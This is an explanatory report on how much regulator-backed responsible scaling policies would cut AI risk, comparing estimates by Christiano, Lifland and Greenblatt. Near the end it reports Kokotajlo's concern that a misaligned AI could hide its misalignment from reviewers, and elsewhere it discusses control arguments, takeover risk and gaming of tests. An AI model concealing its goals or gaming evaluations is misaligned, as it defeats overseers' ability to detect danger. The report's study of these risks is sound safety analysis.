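# How much would regulator-backed responsible scaling policies reduce AI risk?

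## What is a responsible scaling policy backed by regulators?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published rule in which an AI developer states what precautions its models' abilities require and commits to stop if those precautions are not ready. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, largely by training them with more computing power. Companies also call these documents frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of them, in which the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, along with the response it will make if a model reaches it. *The current state of RSPs* points out one attraction of this approach, which is that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

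In a regulator-backed regime, a public authority sets or approves the rule, checks that developers follow it, and enforces it on all developers whose models could pose the danger.

### The five parts of a policy

Take an invented model, Heron, which a company is training and hopes to sell.

The company first writes down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that changes what it must do. Heron reaches the threshold if it could substantially help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a biological weapon, even if it normally refuses to. Refusals don't count because someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. In the first such policy that any company put into effect, Anthropic (2023) wrote that a thief could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training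 cost.

Evaluators then test Heron for warning signs that appear before it can help build a weapon. For example, they check whether novices plan a laboratory procedure better with the model than without it. They have to use the best prompting and extra training they know, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to test often enough. Anthropic planned a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods), and set its warning thresholds about sixfold below the level that worried it.

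Suppose Heron becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm should sound from 100 upwards. A test at 90 finds nothing. The next test, at 360, sets off the alarm while Heron is still short of 600. With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model cannot cross the sixfold buffer between tests, provided the company has guessed the dangerous level correctly. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so that guess could be wrong.

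Once the alarm is triggered, the company must take protective measures. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original general statement of the idea, named two for biological weapons. Users, including the company's own staff, must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and security must be good enough that nobody can steal the weights and run them without restrictions. Suppose Heron's makers have met the first requirement. Their filters catch weapons questions, and specialists spent weeks trying to get round them and failed. But their security falls short of the second, because a competent criminal group could probably break in.

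So the company must stop, and what it must stop depends on which measure is missing. A developer without reliable safeguards against misuse would, according to METR, have to withhold the model from all use, even inside the company. A developer without adequate security would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities. Heron's makers lack adequate security, so they pause training. This pause is conditional because it began only when a dangerous capability appeared and the protective measures fell short. An unconditional pause would have started without waiting for either condition.

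The rule for resuming decides how long the stop lasts. Anthropic set out several branches:

- If closer study showed that the alarm was too sensitive, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and carry on.
- If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay off until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

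Heron really is close to the threshold. Training pauses for eight months while its makers rebuild their security, then resumes until the next threshold. The pause lasts as long as the work takes, since the rule sets no fixed length. Other protective measures could take far longer. METR thought that if an AI could cause human extinction, adequate protection might require major advances in basic science on no predictable schedule, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

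### Where the idea came from

ARC Evals, a group that tested language models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably act as intended). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited both. A week later, ARC Evals described the general scheme under the headings of limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. ARC Evals changed its name to METR on 4 December.

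During public debate in October, some readers of the ARC Evals page worried that the group would seem to offer scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional stop as a good substitute for an immediate and reliable global pause. On 26 October, the group revised the page to say that voluntary commitments were insufficient to contain the risks and that it had no intention of replacing regulation, "now or in the future".

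Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, took the same line on regulation, and also made the claim of a possible tenfold cut in risk that set off much of the later dispute. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that if everyone shared his view of the danger the world would pause now. He backed scaling policies anyway, partly because people who think the danger remote could accept them too, and he expected good regulation to come more easily from that broader agreement. (Karnofsky had helped with the framing of the ARC Evals proposal. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

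Critics objected to how the policies handled risk, as well as to the missing regulator. simeon_c (2023), who came to the subject from work on AI standards, made this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Ordinary risk management starts by setting how likely and how severe a harm the operator may tolerate, as nuclear regulators do for damage to a reactor core. Scaling policies instead set their limits by capability. A company could therefore meet every condition in its own policy without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable, so simeon_c thought the word "responsible" was misleading.

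In the same month, the British government listed best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called the list the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a review of the policies companies offered for the British summit that November, found that none were close to adequate, though some were better than others in important ways. It also faulted the government's list for leaving out independent risk assessments.

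### Three versions of the regime

People who argue over what a "well-implemented" scaling policy would achieve often have different regimes in mind.

**A voluntary company policy** binds only the company that wrote it, and only while that company keeps it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. A good implementation would have thresholds precise enough for an outsider to tell when a model had crossed them, tests that outsiders could check, money set aside to survive a pause, and no quick way for management to rewrite the rules. Even so, a company could follow its policy and continue scaling if the policy allowed exceptions. METR suggested a clause under which a developer whose rivals were scaling regardless might in some scenarios continue too, if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and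 said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. simeon_c thought such a clause "kills commitments".

**A national legal requirement** applies even to companies that would never volunteer. Good implementation here means few gaps and an authority that can forbid training as well as release, has testers with real access to the models, and decides for itself when a stop may end. Karnofsky worried that bans on large training runs could leave out better algorithms and later improvements to existing models, and that enforcement could be so loose that it amounts to an honour system, under which cautious people leave the field and the others race ahead. Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and follow a framework,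 but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it covers reporting and not authority over deployment.

Even a flawless national law would leave foreign developers free to keep building AI. Its effect would therefore depend partly on lead time, which is how long a cautious country can slow down before a less cautious one overtakes it.

**An internationally coordinated regime** applies equivalent rules wherever anyone could build the most capable models. METR mentioned treaties, conditional sanctions and diplomatic pressure as possible ways to enforce it. When a commenter challenged his figure, Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination", with export controls on countries that lagged behind. He pictured standards that would identify more than 90% of unsafe systems. He assumed a great deal of political will, though significantly less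 than a global moratorium would need.

The commenter had read "very good" as roughly the 95th percentile of the policies one could realistically hope for. After several replies he conceded that the two of them might be describing much the same thing, although he still thought 90% was too low a bar. They were discussing a single sentence that one of them had written. Estimates from people who never discussed what they meant can easily differ by more than that, and anyone who applies a figure meant for the international regime to a voluntary policy will badly overstate what the policy does.

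### What the estimates measure

Estimates also cover different outcomes. Extinction means that no humans survive. AI takeover means that AI systems with their own aims end up in control, which Karnofsky calls "a world run by misaligned AI", though people might survive it. Wider catastrophe includes much smaller events. Anthropic set its threshold for catastrophe at roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. This includes attacks by people whom the model helped.

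A regime can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, strictly enforcing Heron's biological threshold might prevent several catastrophes but barely reduce the chance of a takeover.

An estimate for any outcome starts from a baseline risk, the probability that the estimator gives that outcome without the regime. Three hypothetical people might then report the following.

| Estimator | Baseline risk | Risk under the regime | Reduction factor | Removed share | Fall in percentage points |
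|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 5% | 4 | 75% | 15 |
| Ben | 4% | 1% | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Cleo | 20% | 16% | 1.25 | 20% | 4 |

The reduction factor is the baseline divided by what is left. For Ana, that is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The removed share is the fraction of the baseline that is gone, which for her is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. This share equals 1 − (1 ÷ factor), so large factors sound further apart than they are. Going from a factor of 5 to a factor of 10 raises the removed share only from 80% to 90%.

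Percentage points give the difference between the two risks, and they can reverse a ranking based on the proportion of risk removed. Ben expects the regime to remove three quarters of the risk, while Cleo expects it to remove a fifth. But Cleo expects the larger reduction in percentage points, 4 against Ben's 3, because she thinks the risk without the regime is much higher. Ana and Ben agree about what proportion of the risk the regime would remove and disagree only about how high the risk is without it.

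Most of the dispute about scaling policies is over how much they would reduce risk. Some people expect a large reduction because they think tests will usually reveal dangerous abilities before those abilities cause a catastrophe, and that governments could then pause development for as long as the safety work takes. Others expect a small reduction because they suspect alignment is too hard to solve during any pause that governments could realistically maintain, even if the tests work almost perfectly.

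## What numbers have researchers given, and can they be compared?

Nearly all published estimates of how much a regulator-backed regime would reduce AI risk come from a few forum posts and comments from October 2023. The people who gave them hedged heavily and presented no model to support them. The most optimistic expected very good scaling policies to remove about 90% of the risk, and the least optimistic expected about 13%.

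### Christiano's tenfold cut

Christiano wrote that a very good scaling policy, if implemented effectively, could cut risk dramatically, with "perhaps a 10x reduction". He had international coordination in mind. The figure mostly reflected how likely he thought it was that clear evidence of danger would arrive before a catastrophe.

He gave no baseline next to the factor, but he wrote in the same post that even after a tenfold cut, people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not being responsible. If 1% is the risk that remains after the cut, the baseline is about 10%. That is consistent with *My views on "doom"*, a list of probabilities he had published in April 2023, where he gave an 11% chance that most humans would die because of an AI takeover.

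The factor of 10 doesn't automatically apply to someone with a different baseline estimate of risk. Christiano allowed that a more pessimistic person might put the probability of a global catastrophe above 10% even if every developer implemented a very good policy. If such policies cut risk tenfold, that person's baseline would have to be above 100%, which is impossible. So the pessimist must think that the same policies reduce risk by a smaller factor, as well as that the initial risk is higher.

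### Lifland's reply

The commenter who challenged Christiano appears to have been Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster. He found a tenfold cut in risk hard to believe because he thought the outcome depended largely on how difficult alignment is, and he doubted that a pause of a few years would make enough difference. Another participant then pointed to the large effects of safety regulation in other industries. Lifland withdrew an argument based on the usual size of policy effects and said he had raised his estimate of the risk reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, or from about 13% to 20%.

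He called 1.25 his "independent impression", which on these forums usually means what someone thinks before taking into account that other informed people disagree. He also said he had become less sceptical of the tenfold figure. The number he would have bet on may therefore have been higher than 1.25.

In the same exchange, Lifland at first doubted that a thousandfold increase in safety effort would cut the risk by more than about 5%. He later edited his comments to say that he had partly confused how much the extra effort would reduce risk with how much the small community of people worried about AI catastrophe could change by its own actions. Once he had separated the two, a reduction of about 20% from the extra effort seemed reasonable to him.

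Campaigning for a regime can reduce risk much less than the regime itself would. Suppose a regime would remove 50% of the risk, and a campaign raises the chance of getting that regime from 10% to 20%. The campaign then removes about 5% of the risk in expectation. A campaigner deciding how to spend the next year needs the 5% figure, while a legislator deciding how to vote needs the 50% figure.

Lifland also gave a forecast for a strong international treaty. In worlds where such a treaty came into force, he thought it would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, a factor of 1.2. He again cited the difficulty of alignment, as well as the difficulty of enforcing treaties. In March 2026 he added a note saying he no longer agreed with this forecast, but he gave no replacement figure and didn't say whether he had become more or less hopeful. He attached no such note to the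 1.25, but it came from much the same doubts about alignment, so it is risky to quote it as his present view.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave the most detailed set of figures, in a comment that appears to be his. He put the overall probability of "doom" at 35%, and then gave the probability he would assign under each of three policies:

- 25% if an executive order paused scaling in 2024.
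- 5% if a law passed in 2024 created a good regulatory agency that applied something like scaling policies together with safety arguments.
- 3% if countries coordinated fully and strongly on a pause of all AI-related progress for ten years or more, beginning with hardware research and chip manufacturing.

Greenblatt described the numbers as not well considered, and said that the 5% depended heavily on details and political buy-in. He was replying to an essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who campaign to stop the development of highly capable AI. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. Greenblatt argued that many of those people thought policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10%. He said he was disputing the claim about what they believed, and leaving aside whether they were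 right. His numbers illustrated that point of view, though he offered them as roughly his own.

The 5% also covers more than a scaling policy. It assumes that before going ahead, a developer must make a safety argument, which is a reasoned case that a particular model is safe to build or use under stated conditions. Greenblatt discussed such cases in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue he published on 29 October 2023 with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He thought that good safety cases built on an understanding of a model's internal workings were quite unlikely within five years, so a rule that demanded them would be close to a ban. The 5% could therefore apply to supervised development or to a stop lasting years, depending on what his imagined regulator accepted as an argument. Greenblatt said that his regulated regime would get its results partly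 by stopping "in worlds where this appears needed".

In the dialogue he also agreed with most of Christiano's post but was less optimistic about a tenfold cut in risk, writing that "maybe 5x seems pretty doable? Idk". His baseline was somewhat higher than Christiano's, so he did not expect scaling policies to bring the risk down to 1%. If he had the same 35% in mind, a fivefold cut would leave 7%. He offered both numbers loosely, so the difference between 5% and 7% is not meaningful.

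Other figures in the dialogue concern technical safeguards and don't belong with the estimates for a regime. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that developers could make good "control" arguments for early transformative AI, meaning models that might, for example, speed up human research on machine learning thirtyfold. A control argument shows that a model could not do anything seriously dangerous without getting caught, even if it tried. He expected such arguments to come with a three- to fivefold cut in risk, and thought developers might reach five- to fifteenfold by adding other kinds of testing and trying very hard. He also said that control gets much harder as models become more capable. A regulator could require all this, but whether the methods work is a separate uncertainty from whether anyone makes developers use them.

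Greenblatt later added a note to the dialogue saying that he roughly stood by his comments but felt somewhat more cynical, partly because of events and partly because he had been trying to argue the optimistic case at the time. He wished he had said that companies probably won't pause unilaterally, so voluntary policies would have to help by building consensus or spurring work on countermeasures. He also thought companies were unlikely to commit in advance to specific tests that nobody could game. He had more hope for a commitment to let a third party see the evidence, including the company's internal knowledge, and state publicly how large the risk was.

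He gave no new factor. His first complaint does little damage to the estimate for a regulator, since a law would not rely on one company stopping while its rivals carried on. The complaint about tests carries over more easily, because developers can train a model to do well on an official test too. (In 2025 Greenblatt published a separate set of risk estimates for five scenarios, Plans A to E, which depend heavily on lead time.)

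### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Baseline risk | Risk left | Reduction factor | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: very good scaling policies, international coordination | about 10% (inferred) | about 1% | "perhaps" 10 | about 9 |
| Greenblatt: pause by executive order in 2024 | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 10 |
| Greenblatt: good regulator, scaling policies and safety arguments | 35% | 5% | 7 | 30 |
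| Greenblatt: international pause of ten years or more, including hardware | 35% | 3% | 11.7 | 32 |
| Greenblatt in the dialogue: very good scaling policies | higher than Christiano's | more than 1% | "maybe" 5 | not given |
| Lifland: very good scaling policies, before the exchange | not given | not given | 1.15 | not given |
| Lifland: the same, after the exchange | not given | not given | 1.25 | not given |
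| Lifland: strong treaty (disowned in March 2026) | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 10 |

Some people did not give a number. METR thought that widespread adoption of high-quality scaling policies would "significantly reduce" the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual, which could mean reducing it by a factor of 1.25 or of 10. simeon_c expected the framework that companies and ARC Evals proposed in 2023 to be "negative by default", meaning that it would increase risk, which would be a factor below 1. But a regulator could fix some of what he disliked about that framework.

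Greenblatt's figures are the easiest to compare with one another because he wrote them down together. He estimated that a good regulator would reduce risk by 30 percentage points and a long international pause by 32, though these reductions look further apart when expressed as factors of 7 and 11.7. Christiano likewise thought that scaling policies could get most of the benefit of a durable global pause. Greenblatt expected an executive-order pause to leave five times as much risk as the regulator would, so he evidently did not think that stopping sooner was always safer.

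Between one person's figures and another's, the comparison is much weaker.

### Did they have the same regime in mind?

Lifland defined "very good" by what one could realistically hope for, and Christiano by what the regime would contain. If governments become more willing to regulate, the 95th percentile of what one could realistically hope for rises. Lifland's "very good" would then mean a stronger regime, while Christiano's would mean the same regime as before.

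This misunderstanding explains only a little of the disagreement. Lifland conceded that the two men might mean much the same regime, and he dropped his objection that some countries would refuse to join, but the highest factor of risk reduction he gave was 1.25. Their estimates for roughly the same regime therefore differ about eightfold.

It is less clear whether Greenblatt meant a national or an international regulator. He mentioned a law passed in 2024 but no other countries, and he specified "full and strong" international coordination only for the ten-year pause. If he meant a national law, his factor of 7 is a stronger claim than a comparison with Christiano's 10 suggests, because the law would not cover foreign developers. He gave his factor of 5 in the dialogue in response to Christiano's post, so there he presumably meant Christiano's international regime.

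All of these reduction factors also apply only if the regime exists and works. Christiano said his main concern was whether developers would really adopt good policies and implement them effectively. Suppose someone accepts his tenfold cut but thinks there is only an even chance of getting such a regime, with a baseline risk of 10% in both cases and no reduction without the regime. The expected risk is then 5.5%, the average of 10% without the regime and 1% with it. Doubt about adoption alone has reduced the expected cut from tenfold to a factor of about 1.8, which is less than half of the baseline risk.

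### How much of the fall is the law's doing?

Greenblatt said that his figures included evidential updates, which reflect what a law's passage suggests about a country as well as what the law does. If a country passes a good AI law, its government is probably competent, its voters probably take the danger seriously, and its companies may already have been spending heavily on safety. These conditions would make a catastrophe less likely even if the bill had narrowly failed.

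There are two ways to estimate risk under a law. An evidential estimate is the risk you would expect if you learned that the law had passed. A causal estimate is the difference the law itself makes, with everything else held fixed. Comparing 35% with 5% gives a sevenfold reduction, but if the kind of world that passes such a law would have had a 15% risk without it, the law itself only cuts the risk from 15% to 5%, a threefold reduction.

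In this example, a good law passes in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. The numbers here are invented, except for the 35% and the 5%.

| | Number of futures | Catastrophes | Catastrophes if the law had failed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| The law does not pass | 80 | 34 | 34 |
| All futures | 100 | 35 | 37 |

Catastrophe happens in 35 of the 100 futures, which matches Greenblatt's overall 35%. It happens in 1 of the 20 futures with the law, which matches his 5%. Without the law, it would happen in 3 of those 20, so the law cuts their risk threefold. Comparing them with the 80 futures without the law, where the risk is 42.5%, would suggest an 8.5-fold cut, but most of the difference between the two groups existed before anyone voted on the law.

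Greenblatt's 35% is his overall probability, so it already includes whatever chance he gave to good laws passing. The baseline, meaning the probability without the regime, is slightly higher, at 37% in the table's example. The difference would be even smaller if the law were less likely.

None of this shows what the law would do in the other 80 futures, which are the ones that matter to anyone trying to persuade a reluctant government. If the law cut risk threefold there too, it would reduce 34 catastrophes to about 11, preventing about 23, compared with the two it prevents where it passes easily. But a government pushed into a law it doesn't want may staff the agency badly and grant exemptions. Greenblatt's remark about political buy-in suggests he expected the benefit to depend on government support, which is missing in those futures.

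The passage of a strict law could also be evidence of higher risk. Governments might pass one because something frightening has happened, and frightening events are more common in worlds where AI is dangerous. If the worlds that pass the law would otherwise have had a 50% risk, then cutting it to 5% is a tenfold reduction, and the comparison with 35% understates the law's effect. Greenblatt's own example points towards the opposite update, which makes a policy look more effective than it is. He said that if the world had achieved very strong international coordination on pausing AI, other good things were probably happening too. This applies most to his 3% figure, which requires the most coordination, so those other good things may explain more of the apparent risk reduction from the long pause than from the regulator.

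Lifland's treaty forecast, which he no longer holds, was an estimate of the treaty's causal effect. He compared the risk with and without the treaty in the worlds where it came into force. Christiano also wrote about the effect a policy could have on the risk. Greenblatt's sevenfold fall also reflects whatever else would be going well in a world that passed the law, which the other two researchers' numbers seem to leave out, so comparing it with theirs requires a correction. Nobody knows how large that correction should be, because Greenblatt never gave the risk he would expect in a world that was ready to pass the law but, by bad luck, didn't.

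### Which disasters count?

Christiano's April 2023 list also included a 15% probability that humanity would ruin its future during a period of accelerated technological change in some way other than AI takeover or mass death, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Another commenter asked him whether a very good scaling policy would cut that risk tenfold as well, and thought the claim of a tenfold reduction was rather misleading if it would not.

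Christiano replied that scaling policies could not address these risks, and that very few AI policies could. He didn't expect much from a pause either, because it would help mainly by slowing technological change in general, and he wasn't sure society was becoming better prepared at any appreciable rate. The commenter answered that a pause would at least give the idea of preparing a chance to catch on, and gave the example of digital money based on cryptography, which interested only a tiny group of enthusiasts for years before Bitcoin suddenly made it famous.

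Christiano gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He divided this into 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for everything else. Of the 22 points for takeover, he attributed 15 to AI systems that humans build and 7 to a later takeover by AI systems that other AI systems build. The 15% for everything else makes a large difference to the sum. The table applies the tenfold cut to different parts of his list and leaves the rest unchanged.

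| What the regime cuts tenfold | Risk left out of 46% | Reduction factor | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and other mass death (31%) | 18.1% | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| All takeover (22%) | 26.2% | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Only takeover by AI that humans build (15%) | 32.5% | 1.4 | 13.5 |

On the most generous of these readings, the tenfold cut becomes a 2.5-fold cut. Even a perfect regime, one that removed all of the takeover and mass-death risk, could do no better than 46 ÷ 15, or about 3. Christiano warned his readers not to take the list as precise, so the decimals mean little. But the limit would stay low even if the numbers changed quite a lot, because the regime leaves a large part of the risk untouched.

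These calculations also slightly overstate the regime's benefit, because a world that avoids an AI takeover could still go wrong during the period of rapid change. On Christiano's numbers, 69 futures in 100 avoid takeover and mass death, but 15 of those 69, or a little over a fifth, go wrong in some other way. If the futures the regime saves from takeover went wrong at the same rate, the 28-point reduction in the table's first row would shrink by about 6 points. The remaining risk would be about 24% and the reduction factor about 1.9.

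I don't think this refutes Christiano.

He was writing about dangers that tests can reveal and safeguards can contain, and a tenfold cut may still be right for those. But a reader who takes "a tenfold reduction in AI risk" to cover every way AI could ruin the future will expect a factor roughly four times too large.

Greenblatt didn't say which outcomes his "doom" covers. The essay he was answering was about everyone dying, but he also used the broader term "X-risk", which normally includes permanent disasters that people survive. Lifland's treaty forecast was for "AI catastrophe", which may be broader still. If Greenblatt's 35% had included anything like the 15% Christiano gave to dystopias and unwise commitments, a regulator could hardly have brought the total down to 5%, so he probably left most of those outcomes out.

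### The risk that remains

Lifland gave no baseline with his factor of 1.25, but in a later comment he put the probability of a misaligned takeover at roughly 35% to 55%. At the midpoint of that range, dividing by 1.25 would lower the risk from 45% to 36%, a reduction of 9 percentage points. Christiano's tenfold reduction, from about 10% to about 1%, is also about 9 points.

The match is partly coincidence, since Christiano's 10% is for extinction and Lifland's range is for takeover. If Christiano's tenfold cut applied to his own 22% for takeover, it would remove about 20 percentage points of risk, roughly twice as much as Lifland expects the regime to prevent. Even then, the gap between them would be much smaller than their factors of 10 and 1.25 suggest.

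They differ far more over how much risk would remain. For takeover, Christiano's remaining risk is about 2% and Lifland's is about 36%. Most of Lifland's comes from worlds where alignment is too hard for the regime's extra time and effort to solve. Those worlds both raise his baseline risk and lower the factor by which the regime reduces it, which is why the pessimist in Christiano's post couldn't just apply the factor of 10. Lifland thought their biggest disagreement was over how much a many-year pause and a thousandfold increase in safety effort could reduce the risk.

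Both Christiano's and Lifland's numbers support a strong case for the law, because cutting the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 9 percentage points would be an enormous achievement. If Christiano is right, the law would deal with most of the takeover problem, but if Lifland is right, enough risk would remain that legislators would need to look for other measures immediately.

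## What has to go right for risk to fall tenfold?

Risk falls tenfold only if, in almost every world heading for catastrophe, people recognise the danger in time, somebody imposes protection or a stop that holds, and that response is enough. *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a short summary of the idea, describes the same three steps, but claims only that noticing a risk and pausing gives people "a better chance" of putting sufficient protection in place. A tenfold cut is a much stronger claim because it requires each step to work far more reliably.

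### Christiano's case for a large reduction

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. He put the probability that AI would reach the warning threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He still saw a small risk below that threshold and said he would vote for a lower one.

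He then argued that realistic requirements would probably lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause once their protective measures were clearly inadequate. Lifland doubted that a pause of a few years would be enough. Christiano answered that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He didn't know whether the world could sustain one, but he thought it much more feasible with good safety standards already in place and strong evidence of both the danger and the difficulty of alignment.

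He had several reasons to expect a long pause to be enough:

- A world that had halted a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years over safety would not make a normal research effort. He thought the gap between low and high effort was about a thousandfold.
- Researchers could probably multiply their output by several more factors of ten with the help of AI systems, if they used extreme but achievable caution.
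- Strict requirements might make some kinds of AI impractical, which would force developers to try a different approach.
- If nobody could solve the problem, he saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years, so that other technologies or changes in institutions could arrive first.

Christiano assumed a very good implementation when he estimated a tenfold reduction in risk, so the main remaining uncertainty was whether the evidence would come in time. But he thought managing risks would be extremely difficult even after they appear, and that almost all of the risk comes from failing to do so.

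### Multiplying the three steps

The formula below is this report's own illustration, not Christiano's or Lifland's. It covers only worlds that would end in catastrophe without the regime.

Removed share = d × h × s

Reduction factor = 1 ÷ (1 − d × h × s)

- d is the share of these would-be catastrophes that people recognise in time.
- h is the share of the recognised ones in which somebody imposes protection or a stop, and it holds.
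- s is the share of those in which the protection or the stop is enough.

If each step works 90% of the time, people fail to recognise the danger in 10 out of 100 such worlds. In 9 of the remaining 90, nobody imposes an adequate response, or the response collapses. In about 8 of the remaining 81, the response holds but isn't enough. The regime therefore saves about 73 of the 100 worlds, which cuts the risk by a factor of 3.7 and leaves more than a quarter of it in place.

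| Case | d | h | s | Removed share | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step almost always works | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 90% | about 10 |
| Every step works 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% | 7 |
| Every step works 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% | 3.7 |
| Every step works 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% | about 2 |
| Only recognition can fail | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10 |
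| The response is rarely enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 20% | 1.25 |
| The same, with perfect tests and stops | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.25 |

The row where only recognition can fail is closest to what Christiano had in mind, since he assumed a very good implementation and a pause that lasted as long as necessary.

Greenblatt's sevenfold cut in risk requires a regime in which every step works about 95% of the time. Raising each step to 96.5% gives Christiano's factor of 10. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between 7 and 10 is too small to argue about.

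A single pessimistic step is enough to produce Lifland's factor of 1.25. With d and h at 0.9 and s at 0.25, people fail to recognise the danger in 10 worlds out of 100 and fail to impose a lasting response in another 9. In about 61 worlds they recognise the danger and impose a lasting response, but catastrophe happens anyway because alignment was too hard for the time they had. The regime prevents catastrophe in only about 20. Perfect tests would raise that number to about 22 and the factor to 1.29, while doubling s would raise them to about 40 and 1.7. Two people who agree about the quality of the tests can therefore still differ eightfold on how much the regime reduces risk.

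Going by Christiano's own remarks, the last step can rarely fail if risk is to fall tenfold. Suppose people recognise the danger in 97% of cases, which is one reading of "well over 90%", and every stop holds. Then s must be about 0.93. Suppose also that a long pause always works where intense research can solve the problem, and works half the time where it can't, in line with his 50% chance of holding off. Then the unsolvable cases can make up no more than about one in seven. Christiano said he was sympathetic to the claim that more than 10% of the risk comes from worlds where people would have to develop AI in a qualitatively different way. That is close to the limit, although he also thought that strict rules might push developers into the different approach.

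### Is it enough to catch 90% of unsafe systems?

Lifland doubted that anyone could reliably classify systems as safe or unsafe, even with a lot of effort and accumulated knowledge, especially once systems were near or above human level. Christiano replied that regulators only needed consistent standards that would classify a system as unsafe in more than 90% of the cases where it was unsafe.

Catching unsafe systems is easier than reliably classifying systems as safe or unsafe, because it allows any number of false alarms. A regulator who rejected every application would catch every unsafe system. Rejecting a safe system wastes time and money, but it doesn't let an unsafe one through.

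Even so, a tenfold cut requires standards that catch at least 90% of would-be catastrophes. At exactly 90%, d is 0.9 and the factor cannot exceed 10 even if everything else works perfectly. Christiano did say "more than" 90%, and the maximum factor is 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Failures at the other steps reduce the factor considerably. If h and s are both 0.95, the factor is 5.3 when standards catch 90% and 9.4 when they catch 99%.

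Lifland thought 90% was too low a bar, and pointed out that a higher bar requires a longer pause. A stricter standard rejects more safe systems along with the unsafe ones, and developers have to wait until they can produce better evidence. Suppose that in the example above, raising the bar from 90% to 99% lengthens the pause enough that h falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The factor is then 5.0, slightly worse than at 90%. So a stricter test reduces risk only if the pause can be kept in place for the extra time.

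The possible reduction in risk also depends on how many judgements the 90% has to cover. Suppose five developers apply for approval one after another, each with an unsafe system that would cause a catastrophe if approved. If each review independently catches its system 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the ceiling on the reduction factor falls from 10 to 2.4. With ten such applications, all the reviews succeed 35% of the time. To keep the overall figure at 90%, each review would have to be about 98% reliable for five applications and 99% for ten.

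Christiano had a reason to think later reviews would go better than this, because each would build on what people had learned in the earlier ones. By the time the leading developers had stopped because of danger, they would have years of experience with the systems that had alarmed them and an increasingly solid picture of what it would take to proceed safely. A latecomer claiming to be the only developer to have solved safety would face extreme scrutiny.

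Shared evidence can greatly change the chance that all five reviews succeed. If the reviews are so closely linked that they succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 90%. If reviewers instead halve their miss rate after each case, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance is 82%, and it never falls below about 81% however many more reviews follow.

How far this helps depends on why a review fails. If an examiner misreads a result, a colleague with the same data can correct it. But if the tests cannot reveal a certain kind of danger, every reviewer who relies on them will miss it, and more experience with the tests won't help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised this problem in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it was misaligned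 and hide this until it no longer needed to. Reviewers could then pass a dangerous system without ever learning of their mistake, so their miss rate would not improve.

*Responsible scaling policy TLDR* lists three assumptions behind the claim that tests will give plenty of warning: evaluators can think of all the major categories of risk, they can devise simple tasks that signal each risk well in advance, and they can get an AI system to make a genuine effort at those tasks. If all three must hold for people to recognise the danger, each must hold in nearly 99% of cases to keep d at 0.965.

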